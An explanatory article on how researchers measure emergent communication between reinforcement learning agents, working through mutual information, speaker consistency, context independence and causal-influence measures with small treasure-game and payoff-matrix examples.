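# Positive signaling and positive listening: measuring communication between reinforcement learning agents

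## Learned messages and the two questions asked of them

Emergent communication is the study of how artificial agents learn to signal to one another without being given a language. The agents are programs trained by reinforcement learning. Each one tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. Researchers place two or more agents in a shared environment, connect them with a message channel, and let them learn how to use it. Some researchers do this to study how human language might have begun, while others want to build machines that coordinate well and in ways people can follow.

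It is hard to tell whether such agents have started to communicate. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, reviewed the checks researchers had been using and found that some of them could mislead. They sorted the checks into tests of positive signaling, which roughly means that a message depends on something about its sender, and tests of positive listening, which means that a message changes what the receiver does.

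### A game with a free message channel

Treasure Hunt, a game from *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019), has a typical setup. Four vertical tunnels run down from a corridor at the top of a small map, and a treasure lies at the bottom of one of them. One agent, the finder, moves along a second corridor underneath, where it can see the treasure but a wall stops it from reaching the treasure. The other agent, the collector, can walk down any tunnel but has to search them one by one. Each agent sees only the five-by-five square of cells around itself. At every time step, each agent moves and sends one of five symbols. When the collector reaches the treasure, both agents receive a reward of 1 and a new treasure appears in a random tunnel. An episode lasts 500 steps.

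This setting is called a partially observable Markov game. Each agent receives an observation that reveals part of the environment's state. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has observed. The actions move the environment to a new state and produce rewards. Training adjusts the policies to raise the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

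The speaker has an observation $o_S$, sends a message $m$ to the listener, and takes an action $a_S$. The listener draws its action $a_L$ from its policy $\pi_L(a_L \mid o_L, m)$. Its context $o_L$ is everything except $m$ that its action can depend on, namely its own view and its memory, if it has one. One agent may be both speaker and listener.

In most of this research, sending a message carries no penalty and affects the environment only through the agent that receives it. Economists call this cheap talk. *Over-communicate no more* (2022), however, compares a penalty-free broadcast at every step with a channel on which the listener must give up a move to hear anything.

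The symbols start without meaning. If a researcher swapped symbols 2 and 4 in both the speaker's and the listener's policies, every episode would run as before. Any meaning a symbol acquires depends on both policies, and policies from separate training runs can be badly mismatched. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained ground vehicles to drive to a goal that only an aerial partner could see. Partners from the same run succeeded 98 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for partners from different runs. Even the best translation Chauhan and Bera found between different runs' symbols left at least 77 percent of that gap, so the codes differed by more than a relabeling of symbols.

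Agents do not have to use the channel. If the speaker emits symbols at random, the listener does best to ignore them, and while the listener ignores them, the speaker gains nothing by choosing them carefully. Agents can stay in this state permanently. Without added encouragement to communicate, only 28 percent of the Treasure Hunt runs that Eccles and colleagues trained earned more reward than the best run without communication.

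### What a rise in reward shows

The obvious check is to train the agents once with the channel and once without it and compare rewards. Lowe and colleagues found some version of this in every paper they surveyed. They called it a coarse measure but thought it reasonable, since agents that earn more with a channel are presumably making some use of it.

How coarse depends on the game. In a referential game, the speaker sees a target, such as one picture out of four, and the listener must pick it out using only the message. The agents do nothing except send and interpret signals. A listener that guesses among four pictures will be right a quarter of the time, so any higher score must come from communication. If one pair of agents outscores another, it probably has a better code or a listener that reads the code better.

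Agents in Treasure Hunt also move around, which makes it what researchers call a situated game. A pair may earn more because it communicates better or because it has learned to search tunnels more efficiently, and the reward combines the two. *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications by Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), adds that most designs use the same neural network for acting and communicating, so adding a channel also enlarges the network, and some of the gain may come from that. This objection is stronger than the one Lowe and colleagues made, since they still counted a gain as sufficient evidence of both signaling and listening. A control run in which the channel carries only noise would help show whether a particular gain comes from communication.

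Researchers also report reward gain as a measure of listening. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) trained speakers to transmit a learned summary of what they observed. In a game called RedBlueDoors, adding the channel raised their agents' average reward by 0.807, while agents trained on reward alone showed no gain (a change of −0.030, well within the error). The difference is large enough to be convincing evidence that the channel helped, but it doesn't show which messages changed which actions, or by how much.

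The measured gain also depends on which baseline without a channel is used. In the aerial game above, vehicles trained without the channel never reached the goal, so the learned channel appears to add 98 percentage points of success. The gain is 74 points when the baseline is a hand-written controller that also had no channel but succeeded 24 percent of the time.

A missing gain is even harder to interpret. Chauhan and Bera also tested two humanoid robots carrying an object by fixed handles. No channel improved on silence by more than 0.001, even one with unlimited capacity, because each robot could already feel through the object what its partner was doing. A message could therefore be perfectly informative without increasing the reward. They then tested two robot arms holding a bar, where only one arm could observe the target. Learned messages drawn from four symbols gave a success rate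 of 0.562, against 0.494 in silence, a difference that chance could easily produce. A hand-written code with the same four symbols reached 0.936. Only this comparison showed that the arms lacked a clear gain because they had failed to find a code, and not because, like the humanoids, they didn't need the channel.

The same problem has appeared in systems where language models pass each other internal vectors instead of text. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) finds that similar overall effects on performance in these systems can come from components with opposing effects. It proposes asking separately what a message encodes and whether the receiver uses it, a division close to the one Lowe and colleagues proposed in 2019.

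### Dependence, counted in bits

The usual way to quantify whether a message depends on something is mutual information. Take a smaller treasure game with two places, left and right, and two symbols, A and B. The speaker sees where the treasure is and sends a symbol. Suppose 100 episodes produce these (invented) counts:

| | Symbol A | Symbol B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure on the left | 40 | 10 | 50 |
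| Treasure on the right | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Mutual information compares how often each pair occurs with how often it would occur if the two variables had nothing to do with each other:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If symbol and treasure were independent, each of the four cells would have probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two common pairs each have probability 0.4 and contribute 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) = 0.271. The two rare pairs each have probability 0.1 and contribute 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = −0.132. The four terms sum to 0.278 bits.

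Before the message arrives, an observer who does not know where the treasure is has one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin toss. The message removes about 0.28 bits of that uncertainty, leaving about 0.72. A perfectly reliable code would remove the whole bit, while a table with 25 in every cell would give a reduction of zero. Papers that use natural logarithms report the same quantity in nats, which here is 0.193.

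Mutual information measures how strongly two variables are related, but not what a symbol means. Swapping A and B throughout, or renaming the rows, therefore leaves the result at 0.278.

### Observing a message and replacing it

If the rows of the table instead show the listener's action, "went left" or "went right", and the counts stay the same, symbol B is associated with the listener turning right, again at 0.278 bits. This association alone does not show that B makes the listener turn right.

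The speaker's symbol and the listener's action can be correlated even if neither influences the other. Suppose the listener can sometimes see the treasure directly and ignores the channel. The treasure's position then affects the symbol and, separately, the action. In the study of causation, a route that links two variables through a common cause is called a back-door path.

Testing whether a message affects the listener's action requires an intervention. Suppose that in one episode the treasure is on the right, the speaker sends B, and the listener turns right. The experimenter then reruns the same moment with the listener's context $o_L$ unchanged, but replaces B with A. If the listener now turns left, the message made a difference. If it turns right again, B merely coincided with an action the listener would have taken anyway. In the notation of causal inference, the table of counts gives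 $P(a_L \mid m)$, the distribution of actions in episodes where $m$ happened to occur, while the experiment gives $P(a_L \mid do(m))$, the distribution when the experimenter sets the message to $m$. Because both agents are programs, researchers can query the listener's policy twice with everything but the message held fixed.

Eccles and colleagues tried a rougher version in Treasure Hunt. They looked for the symbol that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel. In one typical pair of trained agents, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75 percent of the time when the finder sent a certain symbol. After 100 steps of an episode, they took over the channel and sent that symbol continuously. The collector reached the tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they left the channel alone. Because they held one symbol for many steps, the result doesn't isolate the effect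 of any single message. But the symbol's correlation with the treasure can't explain the result, because the symbol no longer depended on where the treasure was.

### The two definitions

Lowe and colleagues gave each of their terms a formal definition. Let $\bar m$, $\bar o_S$ and $\bar a_S$ stand for the whole sequence of a speaker's messages, observations and actions over an episode. The speaker exhibits positive signaling if

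$$\bar m \not\perp \bar o_S \quad\text{or}\quad \bar m \not\perp \bar a_S,$$

where $\not\perp$ means "is statistically dependent on". In words, the messages carry some information about what the speaker observes or what it does. The listener exhibits positive listening if there is some message $m$ from another agent for which

$$\lVert \pi_L(o_L,\mathbf{0})-\pi_L(o_L,m)\rVert_\tau > 0.$$

Here $\mathbf{0}$ is a vector of zeros put in the message's place, and the double bars measure the distance between the courses of behavior that would be expected to follow. In words, the listener would behave differently if this message were blanked out. (Zeros are a questionable stand-in for silence, and the choice of substitute turns out to matter a good deal.)

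The first definition is about correlation and the second is about intervention, and neither implies the other. For example, a listener that turns right whenever it receives B satisfies the second definition even if the speaker chooses its symbols at random.

Lowe and colleagues call the definitions "very loose" and acknowledge that most agents able to communicate will satisfy them to some degree. Any dependence, however weak, is enough for signaling, and any change in behavior is enough for listening. Even a pair of untrained networks with random weights would normally pass both tests, because the speaker's weights tie its messages to its observations and the listener's weights tie its actions to its inputs. The definitions are more useful for organizing measurements of how much agents signal and listen. Researchers mostly measure signaling by computing some form of the mutual information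 above. The better measures of listening track how much the listener's action probabilities change when the message it receives changes.

Definitions of listening differ somewhat. Lowe and colleagues first describe a listener as one that updates its belief or alters its behavior, but their formula includes only behavior. Peters and colleagues also count a receiver that processes a message and then disregards it. This is closer to what listening means for people, who hear many things they never act on. It is also much harder to test from outside, and the measures Peters and colleagues list for listening still rely on changes in the receiver's behavior.

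### A report or an order

Suppose the agents pass both tests. The speaker sees treasure on the right and sends B, and the listener turns right because of the message. We could translate B as either "the treasure is on the right" or "go right".

A reporting message depends on what the speaker observes, and the listener must work out what to do. A steering message depends on the action that the speaker's policy favors for the listener. Philosophers call the first kind indicative and the second imperative. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), building on the philosopher David Lewis, ties the distinction to whether the speaker has discretion in choosing the message or the listener has discretion in choosing the response. If a rockfall closes the right-hand passage and the only way round starts on the left, a speaker that reports will still send B, while a speaker that steers and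 knows about the rockfall will send A.

Some researchers have worried that ordinary training favors messages that steer the listener. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, argue that feeding a message straight into the listener's policy lets the speaker transmit a policy for the listener to carry out, so that messages become "merely commands". They would prefer a listener that treats being told about an unseen object the same way as seeing it. In their own test game, a flag is at the end of one of two corridors and the listener has time to explore only one, so "the flag is on the left" and "go left" lead the listener down the same corridor.

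In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) define an instruction as an utterance designating an action and a description as one giving information about the world. A listener that takes instructions literally can only choose at random if the designated action is unavailable, but a description may still help in a new situation. In their simulations, speakers that could use either used only descriptions when the listener would face more than two situations. They note in a footnote that descriptions were often equivalent to instructions because each situation offered only three actions.

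A narrow channel may push messages toward steering the listener. Chauhan and Bera prove that when a message can carry only a few bits, the best one is a function of the receiver's advantage, meaning how much better or worse each of the receiver's possible actions would be than its average. That message need not preserve the speaker's observation, and in their tests, codes that tried to reconstruct the full state lost 47 percent of the value of communicating. This suggests that pure reports of everything the speaker sees will be rare where bandwidth is scarce. It does not show that good messages are commands, since a message can contain the information that matters for the listener's choice and still leave the choice to the listener.

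Positive signaling does not obviously separate the two kinds of message. The action that a speaker favors for the listener depends on what the speaker has observed, so a steering message also carries information about $o_S$. In the two-place game, one could relabel the rows of the table "best to go left" and "best to go right" without changing any counts, and the result would still be 0.278 bits. Positive listening does not obviously separate them either. If B is replaced with A, the listener turns left, whether it has changed its estimate of where the treasure is or simply followed an instruction. Peters and colleagues note that the listening measures they survey do not evaluate whether a receiver can do more than follow instructions. Lowe and colleagues had already written that an agent might send a message to share an observation or to get another agent to act, and that evaluating such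 possibilities would take new metrics.

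## Measuring what a message depends on

Several scores measure how much a speaker signals. They can give very different results for the same speaker, because some relate its messages to what it sees and others to what it does next.

### Four ways to score one speaker

In the two-place treasure game, the speaker again sends A in 40 of the 50 left episodes and B in 40 of the 50 right ones. In this version, it also acts after sending a symbol, either walking along its corridor or waiting. It walks in 45 of the 50 episodes in which it sent A and waits in 45 of the 50 in which it sent B.

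Observation information is the mutual information between the message and what the speaker sees. It can be written as a difference between two entropies:

$$I(m;o_S)=H(m)-H(m\mid o_S)$$

Entropy, $H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, measures how uncertain a variable is. Here $H(m)$ is 1 bit because the two symbols are equally common. Once the treasure's location is known, 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the symbol remain. The difference is 0.278 bits, as before. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the same quantity from the receiver's side, as the average amount a signal shifts the probabilities of the possible states. Receiving A raises the probability of "left" from 0.5 to 0.8, a shift of 0.278 bits, and B does the same for "right".

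In a larger environment, researchers have to decide which part of the observation matters. For example, a finder in Treasure Hunt sees 25 cells. If its symbol depended only on the finder's distance from a wall, the symbol would carry information about the observation, but the collector would have no use for it.

Speaker consistency (SC) measures how closely a speaker's message is related to its next action. Lowe and colleagues compute it as mutual information, $\mathrm{SC}=I(m;a_S)$, from how often each symbol comes before each action. The counts of 45 and 5 give 0.531 bits, so this speaker's symbol predicts its next action better than it predicts the treasure.

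The score originally had a different formula. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), who introduced it in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined the predictability of the action given each symbol with the predictability of the symbol given each action. For one speaker with $|M|$ symbols and $|A|$ actions, the averaged form is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{c}\left(1-\frac{H(a_S\mid m=c)}{H_{\max}}\right)+\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\left(1-\frac{H(m\mid a_S=a)}{H_{\max}}\right)\right]$$

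where $H_{\max}$ is the largest entropy possible with that number of actions or symbols. Jaques and colleagues describe the score as lying between 0 and 1. The formula in their supplement adds the terms up without dividing by how many there are, though, and would give a perfect two-symbol code a score of 2. Averaging, as above, keeps the score in the stated range. All four terms in the example equal 0.531, and so does the score. The two versions of SC agree here only because the example is so symmetrical.

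Context independence (CI) comes from Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*. It measures how nearly each concept has a symbol to itself. For each concept $c$, find the symbol $m^c$ that most strongly indicates it, meaning the one with the highest $p(c\mid m)$. Then average over the set of concepts $C$:

$$\mathrm{CI}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c}p(m^c\mid c)\,p(c\mid m^c)$$

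If the concepts are "left" and "right", the symbol for "left" is A, and the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. "Right" gives the same product, so CI is 0.64. Longer messages require an extra step because it isn't obvious which symbol goes with which concept. Bogin and colleagues estimated the pairings from 1,000 episodes using IBM model 1, an early machine-translation method that learns which words correspond from many paired sentences, ignoring word order.

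The table compares this speaker with six others. In every case, the treasure is on each side equally often, and the speaker walks half the time.

| Speaker | $H(m)$, bits | $I(m;o_S)$, bits | SC as mutual information, bits | SC, normalized | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noisy speaker above | 1 | 0.278 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.64 |
| Sends A and walks on left, sends B and waits on right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
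| The same, but with synonyms: A or C on left, B or D on right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Sends A on left, B on right, and walks or waits at random | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sends A before walking, B before waiting, whatever it sees | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sends A or B at random | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always sends A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Why repetition can look like meaning

Some papers report only the entropy of a speaker's messages, often for a given input, and take a low value as a sign that the speaker has settled on a message for that input. Lowe and colleagues object that a speaker with one message for everything also has low entropy. In the table, the entropy for a given input, $H(m\mid o_S)$, is zero both for the perfect code and for the speaker that always sends A. The overall entropy, $H(m)$, doesn't help either, since it is 1 bit for both the perfect code and the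 random one. Subtracting $H(m\mid o_S)$ from $H(m)$ gives the mutual information between the message and the speaker's observation. Neither entropy alone measures signaling, and neither can measure listening, because their formulas don't include the listener's action.

Normalized SC partly shares this problem. The speaker that always sends A scores 0.5, because its symbol is perfectly predictable whatever it does next, and half of the formula measures that predictability. If it also waited in every episode, it would score a full 1. Its mutual information would still be zero, because a message that never changes carries no information. Jaques and colleagues found higher speaker consistency in agents rewarded for influencing others than in their baseline agents. Some of that difference could in principle come from less varied symbols or actions, and reporting the mutual information as well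 would settle whether it does.

CI has a similar floor. When concepts are equally likely, a speaker that always sends the same symbol scores $1/|C|$, or 0.5 for two concepts. A CI above zero therefore can't be sufficient evidence of positive signaling without a baseline, although Lowe and colleagues list CI as sufficient. In their own tests, random messages had a CI of 0.137 with four symbols and 0.021 with ten. Bogin and colleagues warn that CI is fairly comparable only between setups with the same numbers of symbols and concepts. Even then, a random speaker is too weak a baseline, because a speaker that always sends the same symbol scores higher.

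### Synonyms and whole-phrase codes

The speaker with synonyms sends A or C, equally often, when the treasure is on the left. Either symbol identifies the side with certainty. It also identifies the speaker's next action, because this speaker always walks when the treasure is on the left. Observation information and the mutual-information version of SC therefore stay at 1 bit. CI falls from 1 to 0.5 because the speaker now sends A only half the time when the treasure is on the left.

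Lowe and colleagues note that a speaker can keep a high SC while using several symbols for each input, as long as the sets of symbols for different inputs barely overlap. This is true of their formula, but under the original one, normalized SC falls to 0.75. That drop fits the stated aim of Jaques and colleagues to measure one-to-one correspondence between symbols and actions.

A pair of ratios described by Peters and colleagues keeps synonyms apart from ambiguity. For a feature $f$ of the input, one is $1-H(m\mid f)/H(m)$ and the other is $1-H(f\mid m)/H(f)$. The code with synonyms scores 0.5 on the first ratio and 1 on the second. A code that uses one symbol for two of four equally likely features, and a separate symbol for each of the others, scores 1 on the first and 0.75 on the second. (The survey's text describes lower values as better, but with these formulas higher values are.)

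CI can also be low without synonyms. Bogin and colleagues wrote a speaker by hand that gave each task its own fixed, random string of symbols. Listeners trained with it solved nearly every task in a game with eight colors and three numbers, so the strings identified the tasks. The speaker's CI was only between 0.09 and 0.17, because no single symbol meant "blue" or "two". When the game also had two kinds of mission, success dropped to 0.35, and with three kinds it dropped to 0.22. The structure that CI measures seems to help a listener learn the code, but a low CI is not evidence that the messages are uninformative.

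A learned code in the same study had a fairly high CI of 0.74. Symbol 7 meant only yellow. Symbol 8 always meant blue, but the speaker usually used 9 when the task was to collect three blue blocks.

### Concepts that are goals

In the treasure example, concepts are things the speaker sees, but in most of Bogin and colleagues' experiments they were closer to instructions. Speaker and listener both saw a small grid of colored blocks, and the speaker also saw a picture of a goal, such as collecting exactly two yellow blocks and bringing them to a drop zone. The concepts were the parts of that goal: the mission, the number of blocks and their color. A high CI in this game means that the speaker consistently uses a particular symbol for each part of the goal.

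Bogin and colleagues thus used CI to score instructions from the beginning, but they also computed it for a referential game, where the concepts were the color and shape of an object in a picture. Although they give PAINT as an example of a concept, their comparison across several missions used only colors and numbers, so no score they report tests whether the speaker had separate symbols for "collect", "paint" and "bring". "Yellow" and "two" were still parts of a goal in those games, but they are the parts that sound most like description.

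In *Infinite use of finite means* (Hazra, Dixit and Sen, 2020), the speaker received an instruction such as "push a red circle" and had to pass it on in symbols. The concepts to be communicated included the verb. Hazra, Dixit and Sen estimated the mutual information between concepts and messages and used it as an extra reward in training. Mathematically, this is observation information, because the instruction is what the speaker observes, but the instruction is a command. A high score in such a game therefore shows that the message depends on the speaker's input, not that the speaker is describing its surroundings.

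### Seeing, doing and remembering

SC measures how a speaker's messages relate to its own actions, while observation information measures how they relate to what it sees. SC would therefore have been useless for Bogin and colleagues' speaker, whose only action was sending symbols. A speaker can also score on one measure and get zero on the other. In the table, the speaker that reports the treasure faithfully but moves at random has 1 bit of observation information and an SC of zero. The speaker that announces its own moves and ignores the treasure has zero observation information and an SC of 1 bit.

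Neither measure involves the listener, so every value in the table can be computed from the log of observations, symbols and the speaker's actions. The action in SC's formula is the speaker's own, so SC doesn't measure whether the speaker steers the listener. A speaker that stood still and directed the listener around the map would have an SC of zero.

Measures that look only at the current step can also miss positive signaling when the speaker has memory. Suppose the speaker sees the treasure at step 1, walks on, and meets the listener at step 5. It sends A or B according to what it saw, then keeps walking either way. SC is zero, and the message carries no information about what the speaker sees at step 5. Yet the message perfectly reports what the speaker saw at step 1, carrying 1 bit of information about that observation. For this reason, Lowe and colleagues say that SC is not necessary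 for positive signaling.

Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, trained agents in a game that calls for such reports. Two items appear at different times while the agents are frozen on opposite sides of a grid. The agents must then pick up the items together, in the order they appeared. They can exchange messages only when they are in adjacent cells, which happens after the items have appeared. Trained agents succeeded more than 95 percent of the time, and a simple statistical classifier could predict properties of the items from the messages better than chance. The agents' SC need not be zero, because an agent's next move also depends on what it remembers, but a low value would be weak evidence about whether they were reporting.

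One remedy is to replace the next action with the speaker's trajectory, its sequence of states and actions so far. Peters and colleagues define SC this way, as the mutual information between a message and the trajectory. They credit this definition to Jaques and colleagues, whose published formula uses only actions, and then present Lowe and colleagues' formula as a development of it. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), another review, describes SC as the normalized score linking a message to a future action. For the speaker that remembers the treasure, the trajectory version would be 1 bit and the action version zero, so two papers could report different values of "speaker consistency" for the same agent.

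### When every message is different

The values in the table are calculated from exact probabilities. In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated from a finite number of episodes, which biases mutual information slightly upward. Over 100 episodes, a speaker sending symbols at random will rarely produce exactly 25 in each cell. Its true mutual information is zero, and an estimate from raw counts can't be negative, so the chance errors don't average out. With $r$ rows, $c$ columns and $N$ episodes, the average excess is roughly $(r-1)(c-1)/2N$ nats, or about 0.007 bits in this example.

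The score also depends on how much the input varies. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the information between agents' observations and their actions, not their messages, but the calculation is the same. An agent following one fixed rule scored from 0.004 to 1.000 bits in different runs, because the other agents determined how much its input varied. Likewise, if the treasure were on the left in 99 of 100 episodes, a perfect code would carry only 0.081 bits of information about the observation.

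If the symbols are discrete, researchers can estimate $H(m)$ and $H(m\mid o_S)$ even when the observation is large or continuous. The speaker's network outputs a probability for each symbol, so they can average those probabilities over many observations and take the entropy of the result to get $H(m)$. To get $H(m\mid o_S)$, they compute the entropy for each observation and then average. The trajectory formula in Peters and colleagues works this way.

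Continuous messages are harder. In Nomura, Aoki and colleagues (2025), *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination*, agents draw messages from a continuous distribution, so there are effectively infinitely many of them. Counting then fails badly. Suppose a speaker sends a random decimal number in each of the 100 treasure episodes. No number occurs twice, so each one occurs with exactly one treasure location, and the counts give

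$$100\times 0.01\times\log_2\frac{0.01}{0.01\times 0.5}=1\ \text{bit}$$

Pure noise gets a perfect score.

A simple fix is to sort the numbers into bins. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) did this for the internal activations of agents, using eight bins. The bins had equal width for small agents, but for language models, whose activations were skewed, each bin held an equal share of the values. The study then averaged the mutual information over pairs of single neurons, one from each agent. Measuring each number in a message separately would similarly miss anything encoded in a combination of numbers. If the treasure is on the left whenever a message's two numbers have the same sign, the pair reveals the location, even though each number alone may carry no information about it.

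Estimators based on nearest neighbors avoid bins. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used one that can pair a continuous variable with a discrete one. In the treasure game, it would take each "left" message, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest "left" neighbor, and count all the messages within that distance. If few of them are "right" messages, the two kinds occupy different regions and the information is high. These estimators tend to need a lot of data when messages are long vectors. This study, too, measured internal representations, so applying its estimator to messages is an extrapolation.

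Training a second network to guess the speaker's observation from the message is probably the most practical approach. If $q(o_S\mid m)$ is the probability that this decoder gives to the true observation, then

$$I(m;o_S)\ \ge\ H(o_S)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(o_S\mid m)\right]$$

A decoder that always assigns 80 percent probability to one side, and is right 80 percent of the time, shows that the messages carry at least 0.278 bits. The test has to use episodes the decoder wasn't trained on, because the decoder may have memorized its training episodes. A good result is evidence of signaling, but a bad one may just mean that the decoder is bad. Hazra and colleagues used this method. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) called the exact mutual information intractable and used the counterpart of this method for SC, training a network to predict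 senders' actions from their messages. The entropy term matters when this prediction is used to measure SC, because the actions of a speaker that always waits can be predicted perfectly from any message, even though its SC is zero.

Other recent studies measure how similar messages are instead of using mutual information. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Krishnamachari (2026) trained predators to find prey on a grid. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, to compare ten messages from episodes in which an agent first saw the prey with ten from episodes without a sighting. Messages about sightings were significantly more alike. Hu and Krishnamachari call this similarity speaker consistency, which gives the term another meaning. *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026) averaged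 the similarity of messages about the same class of object and found that senders became more consistent as their messages got shorter.

Similarity within a group has the same weakness as low entropy, since a speaker that never varies its message scores 1 for every group. By itself, the finding about shorter messages could mean that the code became more regular or that messages about different classes became more alike. Hu and Krishnamachari's comparison group helps, because if messages about sightings cluster more tightly than the rest, the messages must depend on the event. But comparing tightness would show no difference for a speaker that always sends one vector for "prey" and another for "no prey", since both clusters would be equally tight, although a decoder could tell the two messages apart every time.

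## Measuring what a message changes

The signaling scores leave out the listener's action. The simplest way to include it is to replace the speaker's action with the listener's in the formula for speaker consistency.

### Counting which actions follow which symbols

This swap gives instantaneous coordination (IC), which Jaques and colleagues introduced alongside speaker consistency:

$$\mathrm{IC}=I(m;a_L)$$

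Lowe and colleagues give an algorithm for the calculation. It starts with a table of zeros that has a row for each symbol and a column for each action. After each test game, the researcher adds 1 to the cell for the symbol the speaker sent and the action the listener then took. Dividing every cell by the number of games then gives $p(m,a_L)$, and the row and column totals of the resulting table give $p(m)$ and $p(a_L)$. The mutual information can be computed from these three distributions alone.

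Jaques and colleagues used IC in games with five agents and many time steps. They paired each symbol with the listener's action one step later, averaged over all the steps, and reported the highest value for any two agents. This value can show whether at least one pair is coordinating. But five agents make 20 pairings of speaker and listener, and the highest of 20 estimates tends to be inflated by chance.

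### Replacing the message within a game

Causal influence of communication (CIC) uses the listener's policy instead of a log of what happened. Jaques and colleagues and Lowe and colleagues developed versions of it at about the same time. The one-step version, which considers only the listener's next action, works as follows in Lowe and colleagues' algorithm:

1. Set up a new game and note what each agent observes.
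2. Read from the speaker's policy the probability $p(m)$ of each symbol it could send.
3. Give the listener's policy each symbol in turn, leaving its context $o_L$ unchanged, and read off its action probabilities $\pi_L(a_L\mid o_L,m)$.
4. Multiply the two to get $p(m,a_L)$, and add up over symbols to get $p(a_L)$.
5. Compute the mutual information between symbol and action for this game alone.
6. Repeat for $T$ games and average the results.

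As a formula, with a subscript $t$ for the game:

$$\mathrm{CIC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{m,\,a_L}p_t(m,a_L)\,\log_2\frac{p_t(m,a_L)}{p_t(m)\,p_t(a_L)}$$

IC uses one table for all the games, while CIC uses a new table for each game, which includes symbols the speaker didn't send. Suppose that in one game the listener would go right with probability 0.9 after B and 0.2 after A, and that the two symbols have equal weight. Overall, it would go right with probability 0.55. The uncertainty about its action is 0.993 bits if we don't know the symbol and 0.595 bits on average if we do, so this game contributes 0.397 bits to CIC.

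If the speaker is certain what to send, only one symbol has any weight in step 2, so the score is zero no matter how closely the listener follows the speaker's messages. The examples below avoid this by giving both symbols equal weight.

*Mastering emergent language* (2019) applied one-step CIC to a navigation task in which a trained guide sends messages to a new learner. In all but one version of the task, CIC tended to fall as the learner trained. The paper's explanation is that the learner relied on the guide early on and became more confident later. That is plausible, but an improving learner also visits different places, where the guide's messages may matter less.

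### Payoffs that change every round

Lowe and colleagues proposed CIC partly because they had found a case in which IC misses listening altogether. Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2, and a payoff matrix gives their rewards for each combination. Each round, both agents see a new matrix with entries drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Before they act, the speaker truthfully announces which action it will take. The listener then chooses the action that gives it the highest reward, given the speaker's choice.

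Here are the listener's payoffs in two invented rounds:

| | Round X, listener plays 1 | Round X, listener plays 2 | Round Y, listener plays 1 | Round Y, listener plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker announces 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Speaker announces 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

In round X the listener does best to copy the speaker, and in round Y it does best to play the opposite. Suppose the agents play 100 rounds, half with each matrix, and the speaker picks its action by tossing a coin. On average, the announcement "1" comes before action 1 in 25 rounds (all like X) and before action 2 in 25 rounds (all like Y). The announcement "2" also splits evenly, so the pooled table has 25 in every cell and IC is zero.

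CIC, averaged over rounds, is 1 bit because the message fully determines the listener's action in each round. Changing the announcement from "1" to "2" changes the action from 1 to 2 in round X and from 2 to 1 in round Y, so each round contributes 1 bit.

With truly random payoffs, in half of the rounds one of the listener's actions is better whichever announcement it receives. The message makes no difference in those rounds, so CIC averages 0.5 bits. IC remains zero, apart from the small upward bias of any estimate from counts, because each action is equally likely to be the better response to either announcement.

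IC fails here because it averages across rounds, and intervening on the message instead of only observing it would not fix this. If an experimenter forced the announcement to be "1" in every round, the listener would still play action 1 half the time, and forcing "2" would give the same result. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use a case with the same structure to reject the average causal effect as a general measure of causal strength. There, a third variable determines whether one variable flips another or leaves it unchanged, and the measured effect disappears when they average over the third. CIC detects the listening in Lowe and colleagues' game because it compares messages within each round and averages only afterwards.

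Pooling over time steps can also hide listening. The agents that Jaques and colleagues trained to be influential had high IC only when it was calculated over steps with at least average influence, and influence was above average in fewer than 10 percent of steps.

### When both agents see the treasure

A back-door path can also make IC positive when the listener ignores every message. In the two-place treasure game, suppose the speaker again sends the matching symbol 80 percent of the time, but the listener can now see the treasure and always walks to it. IC is then 0.278 bits, even though replacing the symbol would never change the listener's action. Lowe and colleagues list IC as sufficient evidence of positive listening, but this pair is a counterexample.

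One way to try to fix this with the existing log is to compare only episodes in which the listener had the same context. This gives the conditional mutual information $I(m;a_L\mid o_L)$. In the episodes with treasure on the left, the listener goes left whether the message is A or B, so the conditional score is correctly zero.

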